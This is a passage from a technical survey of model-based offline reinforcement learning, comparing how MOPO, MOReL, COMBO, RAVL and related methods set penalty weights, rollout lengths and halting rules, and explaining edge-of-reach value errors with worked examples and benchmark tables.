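In MOPO's theorem, the penalty weight is $\lambda=\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, or 99 when $\gamma=0.99$ and the largest reward is 1. Yu and colleagues used weights between 0.5 and 5 in their benchmark experiments. These numbers are not comparable, because the theorem's weight multiplies total variation distance, a unitless number between 0 and 1, while the experimental weight multiplies the size of a predicted covariance matrix, which has the squared units of the state.

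If the network predicts the torso tilt with a standard deviation of 0.02 radians, the variance is 0.0004 in squared radians but about 1.3 in squared degrees. Unless the program rescales its inputs, the penalty for the same uncertainty at the same $\lambda$ is over 3,000 times as large in degrees.

Setting $\lambda$ to 99 with total variation distance would not work on the hopper either, because any error there, however small, makes the distance 1, so the penalty would be 99 points at every step. Yu and colleagues instead recommend a larger $\lambda$ if the program's estimate of the error is too low and a smaller one if it is too high.

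A published penalty weight can also be tiny relative to the values it is meant to offset. In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) examined a penalty on unfamiliar state-action pairs in a controller for industrial processes. At the published weight, the penalty varied 10,000 times less than the predicted returns. It still changed the chosen action when two candidates had nearly equal predicted returns, and runs with and without it diverged from the first move.

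Ni and colleagues relate the penalty to a robust optimization problem, in which the policy must perform well under the worst of a set of plausible models. Lagrangian relaxation replaces the hard limit on how far those models can deviate with a penalty for deviating. On this reading, choosing $\lambda$ means deciding how much model error the policy should be able to withstand.

The shape of the penalty matters as well as its weight. For a single number, a threshold on the ensemble variance is equivalent to one on the standard deviation, but the two differ as penalties. A step with five times the standard deviation of another gets five times the penalty if the penalty is the standard deviation, and 25 times if it is the variance. Lu and colleagues found that the variance penalty never led to high scores on the hopper but gave significant gains on the half-cheetah.

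A method can also use both a penalty and a threshold. Fang and colleagues prove a bound for a method that penalizes a step below the threshold in proportion to its uncertainty. A step above the threshold receives a penalty equal to the largest possible value and ends the rollout. A rollout can cross the threshold only once, so the second penalty enters the bound through the probability of ever crossing. The user then has to set both a penalty weight and a threshold.

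### Longer rollouts with larger penalties

Yu and colleagues searched a small grid for most of their benchmark results, trying values of 1 and 5 for both the penalty weight and the rollout length. They used 25-step rollouts for the task in which an ant had to run at an angle.

Lu and colleagues searched much more widely, trying weights up to 100, rollouts of up to 50 steps, up to 15 networks and six measures of uncertainty. They used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far and uses it to pick the next ones. The table compares MOPO's original settings, which they reran, with the best settings they found for the hopper.

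| Hopper dataset | Original weight and rollout length | Score | Tuned weight and rollout length | Networks and measure after tuning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 1, 5 steps | 4.2 | 4.5, 47 steps | 6, ensemble standard deviation | 12.1 |
| mixed | 1, 5 steps | 66.7 | 5.9, 5 steps | 7, largest predicted variance | 90.8 |
| medium | 5, 5 steps | 17.3 | 37.3, 42 steps | 7, ensemble standard deviation | 69.3 |
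| medium-expert | 1, 5 steps | 24.9 | 39.1, 43 steps | 12, largest predicted variance | 105.8 |

On the medium-expert data, the search kept MOPO's own measure of uncertainty, so the 81-point gain came from changing the penalty weight, the rollout length and the number of networks. Because the search changed all three together, it's unclear how much each contributed. MOPO had scored far below plain imitation on this dataset, evidently because of its settings.

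Lu and colleagues argue that long rollouts provide more data on what the current policy does, and need not be harmful if the penalty is large enough to cover occasional spikes in error. Longer rollouts also rely less on the value estimate at their last step, which could explain some of the gain. Tuning did not help everywhere, and on the half-cheetah's random and medium data the tuned scores were about a point lower than the originals. Each tuning search took around 200 hours on one graphics processor.

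### Choosing settings without the environment

These results show what the methods can do when someone can test many policies in the real environment. A hospital with only treatment records would have to try each candidate policy on patients. The same difficulty arises with penalties for safety costs. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fixed weights on a safety cost tend to be either so small that the policy ignores the cost or so large that it sacrifices reward, and that choosing a weight typically requires online validation. Its method instead adapts the weight during offline training, aiming for a stated cost budget. A MOPO user has no such target for model error.

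One simple answer is to fix the size of the penalty instead of its weight. In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during training towards

$$\lambda \cdot \text{average } u(s,a) \text{ on the recorded data} = \Lambda$$

where $\Lambda$ is a chosen target. If the average uncertainty is 0.05 and the target is 1, the weight settles at 20. Doubling the units of $u$ halves the weight and leaves the penalty unchanged. The target still depends on the reward scale, since an average penalty of 1 is moderate if a step earns 3 points and overwhelming if it earns 0.01.

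With a target of 1, 20-step rollouts, ten networks and the ensemble standard deviation, this rule averaged 49.0 across the 12 datasets, compared with 34.2 for MOPO with its original settings and 65.2 after the full search. The settings were the same for every dataset, although they were chosen partly from earlier experiments with two of the three robots. Using the better of two such settings for each dataset raised the average to 57.8, but identifying the better one again required the real environment.

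Another approach, called off-policy evaluation, estimates each candidate policy's return from the recordings. According to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Paine and colleagues tested selecting policies this way, but only on behavioral cloning and two value-based methods that newer algorithms have since outperformed. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) adds that the estimates were substantially too high in several domains and that the evaluation method had its own settings that needed online tuning.

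Fellows and colleagues propose a two-stage alternative called TOReL, designed to work with methods such as MOPO and MOReL. The first stage tunes the ensemble using the posterior information loss. For networks that predict Gaussian distributions, this loss is the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction plus the networks' spread around that average, both scaled by the predicted noise. TOReL minimizes the sum while keeping the two terms roughly equal. If the error is much larger than the spread, the ensemble is overconfident. The four-legged robot model would fail this check if the mismatch Singh found also appeared on its training data.

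A theorem connects this loss to regret, the shortfall from the best possible return:

$$\text{regret} \le 2\,\mathcal R_{\max}\,\sup_\pi \sqrt{1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathcal I^\pi}{1-\gamma}\right)}$$

Here $\mathcal I^\pi$ is the loss on the states that policy $\pi$ visits, and $\mathcal R_{\max}$ is the largest possible regret. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is useful only if the loss is below about 0.003 for every policy. In practice, TOReL estimates the error term on the recorded data, so the estimate can be low even when the model is badly wrong elsewhere.

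MOReL's threshold and MOPO's $\lambda$ don't change the networks, so they don't affect the loss. The second stage chooses these settings by running each candidate policy in different networks from the ensemble and picking the settings with the highest median return. A policy that relies on one network's error does well only in that network, so the median gives some protection against exploitation, but not against errors that most of the networks share.

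Fellows and colleagues report that TOReL matched or outperformed selection by off-policy evaluation, and did about as well as or better than a method that tunes with online trials. They expect the median to rise and fall with a MOPO or MOReL policy's actual return, but not to predict its value. Their related algorithm SOReL does aim to predict the return, and its average error was less than a quarter of a standard evaluation method's. However, they tested it on datasets collected for broad coverage. They acknowledge that poor coverage biases the estimates and suggest watching for a rise in the spread between networks. Offline selection therefore looks workable on benchmarks, but is least reliable where data are scarce, which is also where the choice of threshold or penalty matters most.

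### When halting becomes attractive

The best threshold also depends on how halting affects the return, which depends on the signs of the rewards. On the hopper, halting is a deterrent even without a penalty, because the policy loses future reward.

In the invented task where every step has a reward of −1, halting with a reward of −51 is better than continuing forever, which has a return of −100. Even if the task ends at a goal, halting still gives a higher return than any route to it longer than about 71 steps, so the policy would do better in the simulator by taking an unknown action to trigger the halt. A stricter threshold would worsen this by making more actions count as unknown.

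An absorbing HALT state removes this incentive if its per-step reward is lower than every real reward, and a large enough one-off penalty also removes it. Kidambi and colleagues searched offsets of 30, 50, 100 and 200, which in this task would give halt rewards of −31, −51, −101 and −201. As one-off penalties, only the last two are worse than continuing forever.

They say that their experience comes from tasks where positive rewards indicate progress, and that the penalty's influence "in other environments is yet to be determined". Lu and colleagues found that the published code has no absorbing HALT state and uses a halt penalty significantly different from the paper's. Anyone who uses MOReL on a task with negative rewards therefore has to check that halting is the worst outcome.

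MOPO can create the same incentive on a task whose original rewards are positive. If steady hopping earns 2 points a step but the penalty is 2.5 points everywhere, each step is worth −0.5, and hopping forever is worth −50. The policy therefore learns to fall over, which ends the episode and avoids those losses. On the half-cheetah, whose episodes never end early, the same uniform penalty would lower every policy's return equally, so it would not change which policy is best.

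### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

If halting is bad enough, avoiding it can shape the policy more than the reward does. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that pessimistic algorithms can learn good behaviour from data with wrong reward labels. The researchers replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negated true rewards. They trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets for the hopper, walker and half-cheetah, and on 15 robot-arm tasks. Each D4RL result averages ten random seeds, with 50 test episodes per seed.

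On the hopper's random and medium data and the walker's medium data, the two algorithms with provable pessimism generally learned good policies from all three kinds of wrong reward. In a few cases, these policies outscored those trained on the true reward. They also kept the robots upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards was designed to encourage this. On most of the arm tasks, the same two algorithms roughly matched or exceeded behavioral cloning's success rate.

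Pessimism and the way people collect data together explain this result. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect maximizes the labelled reward subject to staying within the recorded states and actions over the long term. If the labels are all zero, every policy that satisfies this constraint is equally good according to the labels. In the hopper's medium data, falls end episodes early, so staying within the data for a long time means continuing to hop. Longer episodes also score higher, almost in proportion to their length.

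The effect disappears when there are many ways to stay within the data. All half-cheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, whether the robot runs well or badly, and training on that data with wrong rewards mostly gave policies no better than the recorded behaviour or an imitation of it. Wrong rewards also generally gave worse results than the true reward on the hopper and walker medium-replay data, which contain many different gaits. More varied data can therefore hurt when the reward labels are wrong, even though it improves the best policy available when they are right. The algorithm also matters. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers value estimates for unfamiliar actions, failed almost completely on the walker with wrong rewards.

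The study measures how much a dataset favours good behaviour by dividing the estimated best return by the difference between that return and the worst of the three wrong-reward returns. If the best return is 100 and the worst wrong-reward return is 80, the measure is 100/20 = 5. If the worst wrong-reward return is 0, the measure is 1. The study recommends testing algorithms with wrong rewards as well as true ones, because a high score on the hopper may come more from staying within the data than from maximizing reward.

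The experiment's results depend heavily on how it handles the ends of episodes. For the wrong-reward runs on the hopper and walker, the researchers removed the transitions that mark a fall as the end of an episode. If they had kept those transitions, the data would have included falling as a way to stop accumulating negative reward when the rewards were negated. Without them, whatever follows a fall lies outside the data, and a pessimistic algorithm assigns it a low value.

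The paper's theory covers MOPO and MOReL, but its experiments include neither. MOReL's idealized version should show the effect, because no outcome is worse than HALT, but the practical version might not. With negated rewards, a hopper that earned 2 points a step would lose 2 points a step, and continuing would be worth −200. Halting would incur a single penalty of little more than 50 points, so the policy would learn to leave the region the data covers as soon as it could.

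## Why the methods can fail with a perfect model

MOReL and MOPO treat errors in the learned model as the danger, which implies that a more accurate model should give a better policy. Sims and colleagues tested this by training policies in the D4RL physics simulator itself, which makes no errors. On five of nine datasets, the score fell by more than 80% compared with training in a learned model. They attribute the failure to short rollouts, which leave the algorithm relying on value estimates that it never corrects.

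### Values that training uses but never corrects

MOPO starts each rollout from a recorded state and stops after $k$ steps. The Bellman update for the last step uses an estimated value for the state where the rollout stopped. Often another rollout passes through that state earlier, so the policy tries actions there and later updates correct the estimate. However, some states, called edge-of-reach states, are too far from the data for any rollout to reach before step $k$.

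Formally, let $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ be the probability that a rollout of policy $\pi$ from a recorded state is in state $s$ at step $t$. The state $s$ is edge-of-reach if

$$\rho_{k,\pi}(s) > 0 \text{ for some } \pi, \qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s) = 0 \text{ for every } \pi \text{ and every } t<k$$

The definition printed in the paper covers only steps 1 to $k-1$, but it has to cover step 0 too, because rollouts start from the recorded states and so correct their values. In models with random outcomes, hardly any state has a probability of exactly zero, so Sims and colleagues replace the zero with a small number.

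An invented chain of four states, A, B, C and D, shows the effect. In A, B and C, the policy can stay, which earns 1 point, or move to the next state, which earns nothing. In D, no action earns anything or leads out. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying forever in A, B or C is worth 10 and D is worth 0, so the best policy never moves. The model predicts every transition and reward correctly.

Suppose the dataset contains A and B, and rollouts last two steps. A rollout from A can get as far as C, and a rollout from B as far as D. Rollouts from B pass through C on the way, so the policy acts in C and the algorithm corrects its value. D only ever appears as the last state. Its value remains whatever the untrained network happened to output, say 20. The updates then carry this number back along the chain:

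| Move | Apparent value | Apparent value if D were estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| C to D | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 0 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 | 9 |
| A to B | 0.9 × 16.2 = 14.6 | 9 |

All three moves now look better than staying, so the policy moves from A into the ditch and earns nothing. More training doesn't help, because the three estimates are already consistent with the initial guess of 20 and no rollout acts in D to correct it. An initial guess of −20 would have done no harm, because the policy would have stayed where it was. When there are many edge-of-reach states, training steers the policy towards the ones whose values are overestimated.

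Three-step rollouts would solve the problem in this chain. A rollout from B could then include an action in D, which earns 0, and repeated updates would lower the estimate from 20 to 18, then 16.2, and eventually to almost 0.

The estimates in this chain settle at wrong values, but a neural network's estimates can keep growing because the same weights produce the values of both C and D. Ni and colleagues point out that the value of an edge-of-reach state can drift this way even though no update targets it. Suppose that raising C's value by 1 point also raises D's by 1.2. The next update then raises C's value by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 points, so each increase is 8% larger than the last. After 100 rounds, the increase is about 2,200 times the first.

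### Training in the true simulator

Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator and kept the rest of the procedure. Disagreement is then zero because there is only one prediction, the correct one. MOPO's predicted variance is also zero, but only because the D4RL simulators are deterministic.

Without their penalties, MOPO and the methods built on it are the same algorithm, so one set of runs represents them all. The table compares these runs with runs of MOBILE, a leading penalized method, in a learned model. Each score is an average over six seeds.

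| Dataset | Learned model, with penalty | True simulator, penalty zero |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |

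Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as a remedy, which uses cautious value estimates instead of a penalty on model error. With the true simulator as its model, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets, so short rollouts in a perfect model can produce good policies if the method limits overestimation of values.

These results are consistent with MOPO's theorem, which implies that the best policy in an error-free model is also the best in reality. But the theorem assumes that the algorithm finds that policy, and an algorithm that learns from short rollouts may not.

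The half-cheetah was largely unaffected by the problem. Its score on the mixed data did not change, and Yu and colleagues had also found that removing MOPO's penalty did not change the average return on this robot's mixed data. Even on the hopper, short rollouts without a penalty do not always fail completely. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, MBPO with a learned model scored 56.0 on an earlier version of the medium-expert data. The severity of the problem evidently depends on the robot, the data and the training settings.

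Sims and colleagues also tested models of intermediate accuracy on the walker's medium-expert data by blending the learned model's predictions with the true next states and rewards. MOPO failed as the model became more accurate, even though they retuned its penalty weight.

Short rollouts are meant to limit model errors, so someone who knew that the model was perfect would have no reason to use them. The practical risk is therefore that a user improves the model but keeps the old rollout length. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and gives less protection against edge-of-reach states.

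### Rewards too small to explain the values

The simulator experiment shows that training can fail without model errors, but training in a learned model might still fail for a different reason. Sims and colleagues therefore examined runs with a learned model and no penalty. On the walker's medium-expert data, value estimates grew beyond $10^{10}$.

If model exploitation had caused this growth, the model would have had to predict enormous rewards. At $\gamma=0.99$, a constant reward is worth 100 times its size, so a value of $10^{10}$ requires about $10^8$ points per step. The actual rewards were close to the true ones:

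| Dataset | Average reward in the model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper, mixed | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

This comparison would miss some forms of exploitation. In the invented lunge example, the model predicted the correct reward of 3 points but wrongly predicted that the hopper stayed upright. The average reward per step would have looked normal while the predicted return was far too high. Model exploitation may have lowered some of the scores, but it can't have produced values of $10^{10}$. The sampled rewards stayed below 10, so even if the model wrongly predicted that the robot would survive forever, the value could not exceed 1,000.

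### Correcting 0.4% of the states

To test their explanation directly, Sims and colleagues built a task in which the state is a point in the plane and each action moves it, so $s' = s + a$. Rollouts start inside the square from −2 to 2 in both coordinates and last 10 steps, compared with 30 for a full episode. Training uses the exact dynamics. The edge-of-reach states form a frame around the area that the policy can reach in nine steps.

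Performance improved for the first 25 epochs (rounds of training). Over the next 135, the policy began to favor untried states and actions whose values the network happened to overestimate. It eventually reached the frame, where it got no corrective feedback, and performance collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards.

Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states. This changed the values of only 0.4% of the states used in training, and the policy learned the task. The experiment changed only the suspected cause, so it is good evidence that edge-of-reach states caused the collapse in this task. Nobody can supply the correct values on a real problem, and the evidence from the D4RL robots is less direct.

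### How a penalty for model error can fix the problem by accident

Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties for model error worked on these benchmarks mainly because they kept policies away from edge-of-reach states. Their argument has four premises:

1. Short rollouts without a penalty can fail in a perfect model, so the failure doesn't require model errors.
2. In a learned model without a penalty, values grow far beyond anything that the predicted rewards could produce, so the same failure occurs there.
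3. Adding a penalty for model error to the learned model prevents the failure.
4. The penalty tends to be high where edge-of-reach states lie, because both the model's uncertainty and the number of steps needed to reach a state increase with distance from the data.

In the four-state chain, a penalty of 9 points on the move from C to D would lower its apparent value from 18 to 9, which is less than the 10 points for staying. The policy would then stay, even if the model's prediction for that move was exactly right. With a perfect model, the penalty is zero and the move is again worth 18.

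The fourth premise has the weakest support. Sims and colleagues compared MOPO's penalty with the spread among several value estimates, which is high at edge-of-reach states in the two-dimensional task. The correlation was 0.49 on the hopper's mixed data, 0.43 on the walker's medium-expert data and 0.27 on the half-cheetah's medium data. Even at 0.49, one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. A loose relationship may be enough if the penalty is large at the states that matter most, but a correlation can't show whether it is. Applying the penalty only at the last step of each rollout would be a more direct test.

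RAVL supports the overall conclusion better. It also performs well in learned models without a penalty for model error, which suggests that these errors did little to hurt performance on the benchmarks.

In an earlier comparison, MOPO scored close to zero on the ant-angle task without its penalty. Model exploitation could explain the low score, but so could uncorrected value estimates, and the experiment doesn't show which was responsible.

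The edge-of-reach problem may also explain why Liu and colleagues achieved such high scores with a penalty that does not estimate model error. Their penalty is high around the edges of the data, where rollouts are likely to end in unfamiliar states. It would remain with a perfect model because it comes from the recordings alone. SUMO's distance to the nearest recorded transition would also remain, so the failure in the true simulator does not automatically extend to either penalty. Liu and colleagues accept that the problem exists but treat abrupt changes in data density as a separate bottleneck.

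Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the models for the main offline benchmarks are highly accurate, which is why edge-of-reach effects dominate there. On other tasks, model error and edge-of-reach effects may occur together. For example, in their experiments with camera images, they added cautious value estimates to an existing method but kept its penalty on disagreement, because a penalty weight of 10 worked better than 0.

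### Whether MOReL has the same weakness

Sims and colleagues include MOReL among the methods whose penalty vanishes with the true dynamics. They are right that disagreement would be zero, so the detector would flag nothing and MOReL would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning in an exact simulator. MOReL would still differ from MOPO, however. Kidambi and colleagues trained the hopper policy with natural policy gradient on 400-step episodes. If the algorithm added a value estimate at the end of such an episode, discounting at $\gamma=0.99$ would reduce its weight at the start to less than 2%.

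In a learned model, the halt state gives further protection. A flagged step ends the episode, so the algorithm doesn't need a value for the state beyond it. In the chain, a flagged move from C to D would receive the halt penalty, and the algorithm would never use the wrong estimate of 20 in an update. According to Ni and colleagues, this is why MOReL can use rollouts of up to 500 steps despite severe accumulated errors. MOPO applies a milder penalty and still uses the value estimate.

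Kidambi and colleagues' results without halting look like ordinary model exploitation. In their threshold experiment, the return in the model was about 30% higher than the real return, nothing like the growth to $10^{10}$ with short rollouts. With a perfect model, the two returns would be equal by definition.

MOReL should work in a perfect model because its episodes are long, although Sims and colleagues did not run its planner to check. Its halting rule would not help there, since the halt state would never be reached. A method that combined this rule with five-step rollouts and bootstrapped values would have the same weakness as MOPO.

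### What longer rollouts change

Ni and colleagues found the same kind of failure in learned models by varying when rollouts stop. Their method has no uncertainty penalty. It stops a rollout once disagreement exceeds a threshold, then uses the estimated value of the last state. They set the threshold at a quantile of the disagreement on the recorded data, so a quantile of 1.0 is the largest disagreement in that data.

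| Threshold quantile | Average score, 12 D4RL datasets | Average score, 9 NeoRL datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.999 | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 16.7 |

At the highest threshold, many rollouts lasted hundreds of steps. At a quantile of 0.9, scores were 5 or lower on 16 datasets across all the benchmarks, and value estimates were much higher than the policies' actual performance.

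A strict threshold had the opposite effect in MOReL, where the simulator undervalued the hopper policy. The effects differ because MOReL gives no credit for anything after the stop, whereas Ni and colleagues' method relies on a value estimate that may never have been corrected. Whether stopping at uncertain steps is cautious therefore depends on how the method values what comes after the stop.

Ni and colleagues extend an error bound from Sims and colleagues to explain the benefit of long rollouts. Let $\epsilon$ be the error in the value of the last state, $H$ the rollout length and $\delta_j$ the errors made in the individual updates. The error at the first state is then at most

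$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\delta_j + \gamma^H\epsilon$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, 95% of $\epsilon$ can reach the first state of a five-step rollout, compared with 53% for 64 steps and less than 1% for 500. Discounting alone therefore gives little protection at 64 steps. It also does little for states near the end of a rollout, since a state one step before the stop can still receive 99% of the error. But longer rollouts reduce the share of imagined transitions that end at the stop, from one in five in a five-step rollout to one in 500 in a 500-step rollout. They also let the policy act in states that a shorter rollout would have reached only at its end.

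*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes a trade-off in choosing rollout length. Short rollouts produce many biased value updates, whose errors add up over a long task, while long rollouts give errors in a learned model more time to accumulate.

*ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) made whole-episode rollouts practical by changing the dynamics model. The new model predicts several steps ahead from a single state and the actions taken since, so it reuses its own predictions less often than an ordinary model does. With whole-episode rollouts and an uncertainty penalty, the method achieved state-of-the-art results on D4RL and NeoRL. Other dynamics models did worse at that length because their errors accumulated. According to Ni and colleagues, the ADM-v2 experiments show that long rollouts help most when the penalty is strong, and that very long ones can lower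 performance when it is weak.

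## How pessimism about values differs from pessimism about dynamics

MOReL and MOPO penalize actions for which the model may have mispredicted the next state. Value pessimism penalizes actions whose estimated return may be too high for any reason, and some versions use no dynamics model. The two approaches often penalize different actions, because a large error in the predicted next state can leave the return unchanged, while a small one can greatly reduce it.

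Pessimism about values and pessimism about dynamics differ in what the penalty measures and which state-action pairs it penalizes. Subtracting a penalty $\lambda u$ from the reward changes a Bellman update the same way as subtracting it from the whole target, since $(r-\lambda u)+\gamma Q=(r+\gamma Q)-\lambda u$. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat MOPO as a form of pessimistic value iteration, a family of methods that subtract a penalty from the Bellman target.

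### CQL and unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains only on recorded transitions. Each transition's Bellman target uses the value of $(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the current policy chooses in $s'$. If the data do not contain $(s',a')$, no update corrects its value, and the policy shifts towards actions with overestimated values.

CQL adds a term to the training loss that pushes these values down. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, write the loss as

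$$w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the dataset, $y=r+\gamma Q(s',a')$ is the Bellman target from the previous round, $\mu$ is a broad distribution over actions and $w$ is a weight. The bracketed term lowers the values of actions drawn from $\mu$ and raises the values of recorded actions.

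*Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) describes a common variant that replaces the first expectation with $\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$. This puts most of the downward pressure on the action with the highest estimate. If the Q-function values the hopper's lunge at 300 and hopping at 200, and the data contain only hopping, nearly all the pressure falls on the lunge until its estimate is no longer higher.

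With a table of values instead of a neural network, the penalty has an explicit form. If $\mu$ is the current policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\mathcal D}$ is the policy that collected the data, the update becomes

$$Q(s,a)=y-w\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathcal D}(a|s)}-1\right)$$

Suppose the data policy hopped 90% of the time and lunged 10%, and the current policy does each half the time. The penalty then subtracts $4w$ points from lunging and adds $0.44w$ to hopping. It depends only on how often each policy takes a given action.

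Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that CQL and an uncertainty penalty also behave differently when their weights are very large. CQL picks the most common recorded action, while the penalty gives a policy that minimizes uncertainty and ignores reward. If the uncertainty estimate is too low at some dangerous state-action pair, a large $\lambda$ can steer the policy there, and a small $\lambda$ leaves it free to pursue overestimated rewards. Their analysis concerns model-free methods, but it also applies to MOPO because its penalized reward has the same form.

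Deep-SPIBB limits how far the policy's action probabilities can move from the data policy's, rather than subtracting a penalty from the values. The limit is tighter where uncertainty is higher. At the tightest setting, the method imitates the data, however bad the uncertainty estimate is. Given the same uncertainty estimates, it consistently outperformed a value penalty on two simple control tasks and on Atari games. Another algorithm, MBS, assigns the lowest possible return wherever uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which is close to MOReL's halt state without the dynamics model.

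### EDAC and the minimum of several value estimates

Another way to lower doubtful values is to train $N$ Q-functions and use the lowest estimate in every target:

$$Q_n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,N}Q_i(s',a')\qquad\text{for every } n$$

Taking the minimum penalizes disagreement among the Q-functions. The minimum of ten independent, normally distributed estimates is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below their mean. Suppose the estimates for the lunge average 230 with a standard deviation of 40, and those for hopping average 200 with a standard deviation of 2. The expected minimums are about 168 and 197, so the policy keeps hopping.

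SAC-N, which uses the minimum estimate from an ensemble of Q-functions, often needs a large ensemble for stable performance, according to *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The Q-functions share data and targets, so they can become too similar for their disagreement to indicate much uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) introduced EDAC, which adds a term that discourages this similarity and needs up to 90% fewer networks than SAC-N. If every Q-function overestimates the same action, the minimum is still too high, and ensembles of dynamics models have the same problem with shared errors.

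### Why the same minimum has a different effect in RAVL

RAVL uses EDAC's update and its diversity term, but trains on short model rollouts as well as recordings. Sims and colleagues explain that this changes which state-action pairs the minimum over Q-functions penalizes, because Q-functions tend to disagree on pairs unlike those they have trained on.

EDAC trains on recorded state-action pairs. The next state $s'$ usually appears elsewhere in the same episode, but the action $a'$ comes from the current policy and may be new. Taking the minimum over the Q-ensemble therefore penalizes unfamiliar actions and keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

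In RAVL's rollouts, the current policy chooses every action, so the pair $(s',a')$ in one update is usually one that another update trains, except when $s'$ is an edge-of-reach state, which rollouts reach only at their last step. The minimum therefore mainly penalizes those states, and the policy can depart much further from the recorded behaviour.

This freedom removes a protection against model error. EDAC has no training examples of the lunge that the model wrongly values at 300, so its Q-functions probably disagree about it and their minimum is low. RAVL's rollouts contain many imagined lunges, so its ten Q-functions all learn from the same wrong prediction and their minimum is still near 300. Sims and colleagues treat model error as a separate problem and suggest adding a dynamics penalty where it matters.

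RAVL's benchmark settings reduced its exposure to such errors. On six of the 12 D4RL datasets, Sims and colleagues used single-step rollouts, so every predicted next state was the last in its rollout. The policy could take an unrecorded action without a penalty only if the predicted next state resembled states that began other transitions. This probably kept those policies close to the recorded states, though not to the recorded actions.

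### COMBO and pairs from the model

COMBO applies CQL's idea to rollouts. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of state-action pairs that the current policy visits in the model, $d$ the distribution of recorded pairs, and $d_f=f d+(1-f)\rho$ the mixture on which the Q-function trains. COMBO minimizes

$$w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{d}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d_f}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

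With a table of values, each update becomes

$$Q(s,a)=y-w\,\frac{\rho(s,a)-d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}$$

At $f=0.5$, a pair that occurs only in rollouts loses $2w$ points, a pair equally common in rollouts and recordings loses nothing, and a pair that occurs only in recordings gains $2w$. In the model, lunging forever is worth 300 before the penalty and $300-2w/(1-0.99)=300-200w$ after it. If $w$ is above 0.5, lunging is worth less than 200, so the policy hops.

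COMBO would deduct the same $2w$ even if the lunge worked in reality and the model predicted it perfectly, because the penalty does not measure the model's accuracy. Sims and colleagues include COMBO among the methods that fail as models improve, but their argument assumes that the penalty vanishes when the model is perfect, so it doesn't apply to COMBO.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that for a large enough $w$, COMBO's average value estimate at the starting states is no higher than the true value. The algorithm doesn't use an uncertainty estimate. But how large $w$ must be depends on how much data there is and how biased the model is, so users can't get a value for $w$ from the theorem alone. The balance between recordings and rollouts also affects their bound on how much worse COMBO can be than the data policy, because $f$ multiplies the error from limited data and $1-f$ multiplies the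 error from the model.

They chose $w$ and $f$ without testing policies in the environment. From a small set of candidates, they took the setting with the lowest value of the bracketed term. A low value indicates that imagined pairs don't look much better than recorded ones. A larger $w$ tends to lower this term by itself, so the rule probably leads to more cautious settings. They acknowledge that the rule doesn't produce one setting for all datasets.

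### Two predictions that disagree

The distance between two dynamics models' predictions can be misleading. In an invented example, the models predict the result of a move that earns no immediate reward, with $\gamma=0.99$. On flat ground, their predicted positions are 10 units apart, but both are worth 100. At a cliff edge, the predicted positions are only 0.1 units apart, but one is on solid ground and worth 100, while the other is over the edge and worth 50.

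| | Flat ground | Cliff edge |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between predictions | 10 | 0.1 |
| Bellman targets from the two models | 99 and 99 | 99 and 49.5 |
| MOReL with a threshold of 1 | halts | continues |
| Disagreement penalty with $\lambda=5$ | 50 | 0.5 |

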